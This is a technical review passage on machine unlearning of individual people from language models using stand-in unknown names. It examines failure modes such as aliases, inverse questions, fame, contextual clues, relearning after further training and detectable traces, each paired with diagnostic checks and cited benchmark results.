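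UnDIAL, an earlier method, makes its labels by lowering the true token's score by a fixed amount and keeping the original model's other scores. None of the settings tested brought these labels closer to the retrained model than the original model was, and weakening the adjustment only moved them back towards the original. So a label can seem a sensible description of forgetting and still be a worse guide to the retrained model than the original model's unchanged output. Unilogit's labels were closer to the retrained model than the original model was, and they improved as training went on. The finished model was also closer to the retrained one than the models unlearned with NPO or UnDIAL.

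The same measurement would work for name substitution. A researcher would replace the names in those samples, record the original model's predictions, and compute their divergence from the retrained model's. Unlike forget quality, this compares the models word by word, so it would detect a substitute name that led the original model to place a German historian in London. It would also test the stand-in's minimum requirement, which is that the original model's predictions with an unknown name are closer to the retrained model's than its predictions with the target's name.

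## How the stand-in fails and how each failure shows

A developer who removes knowledge of Stephen King from a commercial model has no retrained model to compare it with. But most errors in the stand-in cause symptoms that the developer can detect using only the original model, the unlearned model and a list of matched strangers.

### Knowledge that arrives by other routes

Yamashita and colleagues put only documents that contain the target's name into the forget set, because this gives them a precise rule. But Stephen King also published novels as Richard Bachman, so a review that mentions only Bachman stays in the retain set. An interview in which the novelist Joe Hill talks about his father without naming him also stays there. Articles that refer to "King" but never to "Stephen King" may stay too.

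The stand-in can therefore remove too much or too little. A retrained model might connect the full name with the novelist King in those articles, so making the model treat the name as a stranger's removes too much. A question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?" contains no name to substitute, so the stand-in leaves the original model's answer in place. Removing too little matters more to someone who has asked for erasure.

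In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) measured how much models reveal about a forgotten fact when asked about it indirectly. They drew facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as triples such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). A direct question gives the first item and asks for the last. An inverse question gives the last and asks for the first, and a multi-step question goes through other facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on only the direct questions and kept the rest for testing. In the first four columns, a higher score means more complete forgetting.

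| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse | Multi-step | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

With NPO, forgetting extended to paraphrases but barely to inverse questions, where the score rose by 0.11, compared with 0.56 on direct ones. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, adds a term to NPO that preserves neighbouring facts. It did much better, though it was still weakest on inverse questions. The last column is harder to interpret because NPO scored well above the original model on facts it was only supposed to keep.

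Aliases look like less of a problem, but the evidence is slight. Liu and colleagues found nine people in their benchmark with an alias, such as José Batlle y Ordóñez, also known as Pepe Batlle. When the question used the alias, the forgetting score rose from 84.1 to 88.9 for their 20-name method and from 72.2 to 86.2 for their version of the Harry Potter method. The methods had barely trained on the aliases, so the scores probably rose because the original model knew less about these people under those names.

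Forgetting also tends to be concentrated on the facts in the forget set. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about 20 invented authors from TOFU, then used gradient ascent to unlearn half of those facts. The average probability of the answers in that half fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For the other half, about the same authors, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624, which was similar to the drop from 0.995 to 0.658 for facts about unrelated authors.

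A developer without the training data has to guess what belongs in the forget set. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this by having a model trained on TOFU write its own 20 questions and answers about each target. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.53 with the real training questions, but only 0.09 with the model's own. The true answers kept an average probability of 0.51 when NPO used the model's questions, compared with 0.03 when it used the real ones. Replacing more of the model's questions with real ones improved the results of most methods. Having the model write more questions also helped, but most methods then did more damage to general ability.

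*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in model editing, which changes selected weights to alter particular facts. Edits computed separately for each fact can conflict, so some paraphrases still produce the old answer. The paper's remedy takes facts about the person from Wikidata, rewords them, and forces the edits to be consistent.

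Training on the name alone avoids this problem because it doesn't need a complete list of facts. But it does not directly address inverse questions, which are questions whose answer is the target's name. To check for this failure, a developer can ask such questions and count how often the unlearned model gives the name. A model that had never seen the name would give it about as often as the original model gives "Jaime Vasquez", which is almost never.

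The obvious remedy is to add documents about relatives, works and aliases to the forget set, but each addition also removes knowledge that someone else may want kept. Joe Hill, for example, has his own career and hasn't requested any erasure.

### Famous targets

An invented novelist can share Stephen King's language, sex and profession, but not his dozens of bestsellers and film adaptations, because anyone that prominent would be in the training data. Unknown entities are therefore always obscure, so the stand-in can show how the model treats an unfamiliar name, but not how the rest of the model would have turned out if a famous person had been left out of the training data.

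Liu and colleagues leave over-represented people out of their benchmark for a similar reason. Knowledge about them appears in so many documents and involves so many other entities that removing it would damage the model. Yamashita and colleagues use RWKU, which consists of famous people. The best evidence for name substitution therefore comes from people with fewer than 2,000 page views a month, while the best evidence for training on recognition latents comes from celebrities. Both teams ran gradient ascent and NPO as baselines, but they used different models and scoring, and neither tested its method on the other's kind of target. This makes it hard to say how much of the knowledge left in Yamashita and colleagues' models is due to fame.

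Ma and colleagues found that entities a model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than entities it had learned in pretraining. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame, because the two kinds of entity also differ in when and in what form the model learned them. It is still a reason to expect worse results for King than for an author in TOFU.

Fame also makes it unclear what a good result would look like. Benchmarks usually reward a model for keeping its knowledge of the target's neighbours, and NEDS trains for this by anchoring ten related facts. That is reasonable for Wilhelm Wattenbach, since a model retrained without him would know almost as much about Rantzau as before. But a model retrained without King would know less about horror fiction, so an unlearned model that kept all of that knowledge would score perfectly and still differ from the retrained one. Dahal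 and colleagues test retention only on facts more than three links away from the forgotten one. This avoids the problem, but it leaves out the closer facts, where the difference would be largest.

A developer can look for the effect by sorting targets by page views, or by how many other pages link to them, and comparing each target's forget score with a matched stranger's score on the same questions. If the difference grows with fame, the stand-in is probably missing something that only prominent people have, and a better choice of name won't fix that. It is then more honest to claim less, for example that the model no longer answers questions about King, rather than that it behaves as though he had never been in the data.

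### Clues in the rest of the text

Name substitution can teach the model the facts it was meant to remove, because a sentence like "Jon studied at Hogwarts with Ron and Hermione" is still about Harry Potter.

The developer can catch this before training by checking whether the original model attributes the target's facts to the stranger. King was born in Portland, Maine. The probabilities below are invented.

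| Text given to the original model | Probability of "Portland" |
|---|---|
| Jaime Vasquez was born in | 0.002 |
| Jaime Vasquez, who wrote *Carrie*, was born in | 0.15 |
| Jaime Vasquez, a native of Maine, was born in | 0.20 |

The second line is a leak, because *Carrie* is connected to Portland only through King. The third line has a higher probability but isn't a leak, since Portland is the largest city in Maine and a retrained model would make the same guess. An automatic test that flagged every rise in probability would wrongly flag guesses like this one, so somebody has to judge whether a clue leads to the answer only through the target.

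One remedy is to replace the clues along with the name, as Eldan and Russinovich did with their dictionary for the Harry Potter books. But some clues are things the model should remember. If the developer renames the town of Rantzau as well as Wattenbach, the training text no longer helps preserve what the model knows about the town.

Using Liu and colleagues' fictitious biographies is another way to avoid this problem. A false biography of King would not mention *Carrie*, so it would give the original model much less information to identify him by. Language models tend to rely on stored knowledge even when the text in front of them contradicts it, and Liu and colleagues intended training on the false biographies to weaken that tendency for the targets.

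A different problem arises when a question describes the target without naming it. Han and colleagues traced where facts about 100 famous people affect a model's answers and found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the name, mostly through the feed-forward networks. Yamashita and colleagues apply their loss at that token, but the question "Which novelist invented the Overlook Hotel?" doesn't contain it. Training changes weights that the model also uses for this question, so it may still affect the answer, but the loss doesn't require it to.

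Their training text is also just the bare name. In "The author of *Carrie*, Stephen King, was born in", the activation at "King" also reflects the earlier words, and the recognition latents might respond differently there. A developer can test this by reading the latents when the name appears in sentences with strong clues and in sentences with none. If the name looks unknown only when it stands alone, the training has not generalised to names in context.

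### Facts that come back

A model can reply as if it doesn't know the target while the facts remain in its weights. Ma and colleagues trained a TOFU model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers. The overlap between its replies and the true answers fell from 0.98 to 0.01, but it still picked the right answer from a list 51.5% of the time, down from 65.5%.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* shows that such a change can happen as late as the last layer. Its method trains a model to reply "forgot" when the prompt marks a topic as forbidden, and to answer normally otherwise. The correct answer forms in the middle layers and remains until the last one, where the model switches to "forgot". This model has to keep the fact because it must still answer when the mark is absent, but the result shows that replies can look right even when little of the network has changed.

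In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the real forgotten state instead of a stand-in. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone, which serves as the retrained model for the task of forgetting Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable.

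A randomly initialised model received the same training. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded each model's fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the retrained model, while the randomly initialised model was about as slow as the retrained one. The results were similar when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

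Both copies had the same correct reference, so the difference came from their starting weights. A better unknown entity therefore cannot solve this problem, at least for methods that train on outputs, because the knowledge was still easy to recover even with a perfect reference. A language and a branch of arithmetic are much larger than one person's biography, so the size of the effect may differ. But in the earlier *PrivUn* result, brief fine-tuning recovered far more private details from a model unlearned by renaming than from a retrained one, which suggests that the effect applies to personal facts too.

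Training on activations doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues also tested RMU, and the model relearned quickly. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report the same for Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous cybersecurity questions. After unlearning, they trained the model on 80% of the forget set and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They had chosen the two parts to share as little information as possible, so a gain on the 20% is hard to explain as new learning. The table gives accuracy in percent, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

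| Model | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU removed 28.9 points of accuracy, and further training restored 25.9 of them, about 90%. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of the feed-forward networks away from their original directions. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make unlearning last.

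Xiao and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set. Unlearning mostly changes these dominant directions, and later training mostly restores them. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that comes back:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of further training steps and $c$ a constant. If the exponent is 3 for one direction, 95% of the change comes back. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and only 3% does. MCU, their own method, therefore removes the dominant directions before it computes the loss. By itself it helped very little, as the RMU rows show. The large improvements came with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions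 from the gradients.

This is a warning for methods that train towards unknown entities. Yamashita and colleagues push every target in much the same direction. A direction that separates all familiar names from all unfamiliar ones could well be a dominant one, which would make the change easy to reverse. That is a guess, but comparing the recognition latents with the directions of greatest variance would show whether it is right.

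The stand-in can also serve as a control in a relearning test on a person. The developer would split the facts about King as Xiao and colleagues split their questions, then train the unlearned model on one part and test it on the other. The developer would also teach the original model the same number of invented facts about Vasquez and ask it the remaining questions about him, which it can only answer by guessing. If the unlearned model gets the held-out facts about King right more often than the original model guesses correctly about Vasquez, those facts were still in its weights.

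Recognition latents allow a related check. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the known-entity latent can make a model invent facts about an entity it doesn't know. If an unlearned target looks unknown to the model, strengthening the latent should make the model invent facts about that target too. If the model gives true facts instead, that would mean the training changed only its recognition of the target.

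Lee and colleagues' remedy is distillation, which means training a fresh model to copy the unlearned one. The copy picks up the behaviour and leaves most of the hidden knowledge behind. To reduce the cost, they also tried a partial version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

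Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights remain). At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes. Developers use unknown entities to avoid computation on that scale, so UNDO makes most sense for companies that were going to distil the model anyway, as many do to make it cheaper to run.

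### Signs of a deletion

Some methods make a model refuse questions about the target more firmly than it refuses questions about real strangers. The clearest examples come from a baseline in which Liu and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer as though it had never known the targets, and not to mention having unlearned anything. When asked about Montevarchi, a Tuscan town that was not a target, the model replied that it couldn't tell much about the place and added a "nervous cough". It also claimed to have no information about Donald Trump.

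Detecting subtler traces may require a classifier. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that simple supervised classifiers can often tell from a model's replies whether it has undergone unlearning. The experiments cover four instruction-tuned models, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and prompts that range from hazardous topics to everyday conversation. Detection accuracy depends on the model's size, the unlearning method and the classifier's training data. The model's activations contain a more robust fingerprint, which persists even where classifiers can no longer detect unlearning from the replies. This fingerprint matters most for models with public weights, because people who can only chat with a model cannot see its activations.

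These classifiers detect that a model has unlearned something, which is less sensitive information than whose data is missing. Neither NPO nor RMU aims at an unknown entity, so the result doesn't show that methods based on the stand-in would leave comparable traces. For those methods to succeed, a classifier given replies about unlearned targets and matched strangers, with all names blanked out, should do no better than chance at telling them apart. Liu and colleagues already blank out names before GPT-4 grades the replies, to keep it from judging whether the facts are right.

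Counting refusals may be enough to reveal the failure for a single target. In Che and Li's tests, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on about a third of the questions about unknown entities. If each refusal were independent, the model would refuse all ten of ten questions about an unknown person roughly once in 65,000 attempts. The true probability is higher because a model that refuses one question about a person is likely to refuse the next, but ten refusals out of ten would still look suspicious.

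Liu and colleagues' method with 20 names carries this risk because averaging over names produces more refusals than any single stranger would. The loss that Yamashita and colleagues use also carries it, because it pushes every unknown latent past a fixed level whether or not strangers reach that level. With either method, the developer could stop earlier, once the target falls within the range of real strangers. A company that wants its model to refuse outright can also avoid the trace by training the model to refuse questions about every person it doesn't know.

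### Forgetting what the model never knew

Most people who ask a company to remove their data are private individuals, and the model may know little or nothing about them. Unlearning their data anyway can do harm, as Kim, Lee and colleagues found when their unlearning request included facts that the model had never learned. The table compares the requests with and without these facts after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

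| Average probability of the true answers | Before | Known facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Facts about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The longer request made the model forget the known facts only slightly better, and it did far more damage to the rest of its knowledge. The damage to the replies themselves was milder, with word overlap with the correct answers about other invented authors falling from 0.640 after the first request to 0.609 after the second.

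The loss function explains much of this. Gradient ascent pushes down the score of the true token with a strength proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. The push is therefore 95 times as strong for a fact the model never learned ($p=0.05$, $1-p=0.95$) as for one it knows well ($p=0.99$, $1-p=0.01$), so the unknown facts dominate the early steps. After 12 steps, the known facts in the request still had a probability of 0.983 when the request also contained never-learned facts, compared with 0.921 when it didn't.

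To see where the damage comes from, Kim, Lee and colleagues estimate how much one step raises the loss on the facts to be kept. If the request contains equal numbers of known and never-learned facts, the increase is approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{known}},\, g_{\text{keep}}\rangle \;+\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{never}},\, g_{\text{keep}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one group of facts. The inner product is large when two gradients point the same way, so that raising one loss also raises the other. Throughout training, the second term was much larger than the first. A fact the model has learned has its own traces in the weights, which gradient ascent can target. A fact it never learned has none, so the gradient falls on whatever the model uses to answer questions of that kind in general.

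Methods that train towards an unknown entity should mostly avoid this. Name substitution trains the model's predictions for the target towards its predictions for a stranger, and if the model has never heard of the target, these are already close, so there is little to change. This is worth testing because it would be a practical advantage of having a reference. It doesn't extend to Yamashita and colleagues' loss, which would keep pushing the model towards fixed levels even if the name was unknown from the start.

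The sensible precaution is to check what the model has learned about a person before removing anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues do this with CONFS, which prompts the model for information about the person, splits the answers into single facts, prompts again for more detail, and keeps the facts that the model produces consistently. They report that CONFS preserves general ability better than other ways of building a forget set without the training data.

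Ma and colleagues' results show how much the quality of this step matters. Their model also wrote its own forget set, and four of the five unlearning methods left it with lower general ability when they used that set than when they used the real questions. The model may have invented some of its answers, in which case the set included things it had never learned.

CONFS keeps a claim if the model repeats it, even if the claim is false. A model might consistently give Berlin as an obscure German's birthplace because the name is German. A retrained model would give the same answer, so training this guess away would move the model further from the retrained one. Asking the same questions about several strangers with German names would expose such guesses, and the developer could then drop them from the forget set.

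### From symptom to cause

Several of these failures can occur together, and one symptom can have more than one cause. The table gives the most likely cause of each symptom and a way to check it.

| Symptom | Likely broken condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the target's name when a question describes the person | Training covered the name but not other routes to the facts | Ask inverse and multi-step questions, and count how often the name comes up |
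| Some facts fade while others about the same person remain | The forget set left them out | Test facts that played no part in training |
| Forgetting gets worse as targets get more famous | The target shaped much of the rest of the model | Sort targets by page views and compare each with a matched stranger |
| The original model gives the target's facts to the substitute | The surrounding text identifies the target | Compare the full text with the bare question before training |
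| The original model tells the same life story about the substitute every time | The substitute is not unknown, or its name suggests the answers | Ask about more facts, and try other names |
| Wrong answers about the target differ from wrong answers about strangers | The substitute's name has different associations | Compare the spread of answers over many matched names |
| The model guesses about the target but declines to answer about strangers | The name is still familiar | Read the recognition latents with the name in several sentences |
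| Held-out facts return after brief further training | The facts stayed in the weights | Compare the rate with lucky guesses about a stranger |
| The model refuses more often for the target than for strangers | Training went beyond the stand-in | See whether a classifier can separate the replies with names blanked out |
| General ability falls while answers about the target barely change | The model never knew the facts | Test what the original model knows before unlearning |
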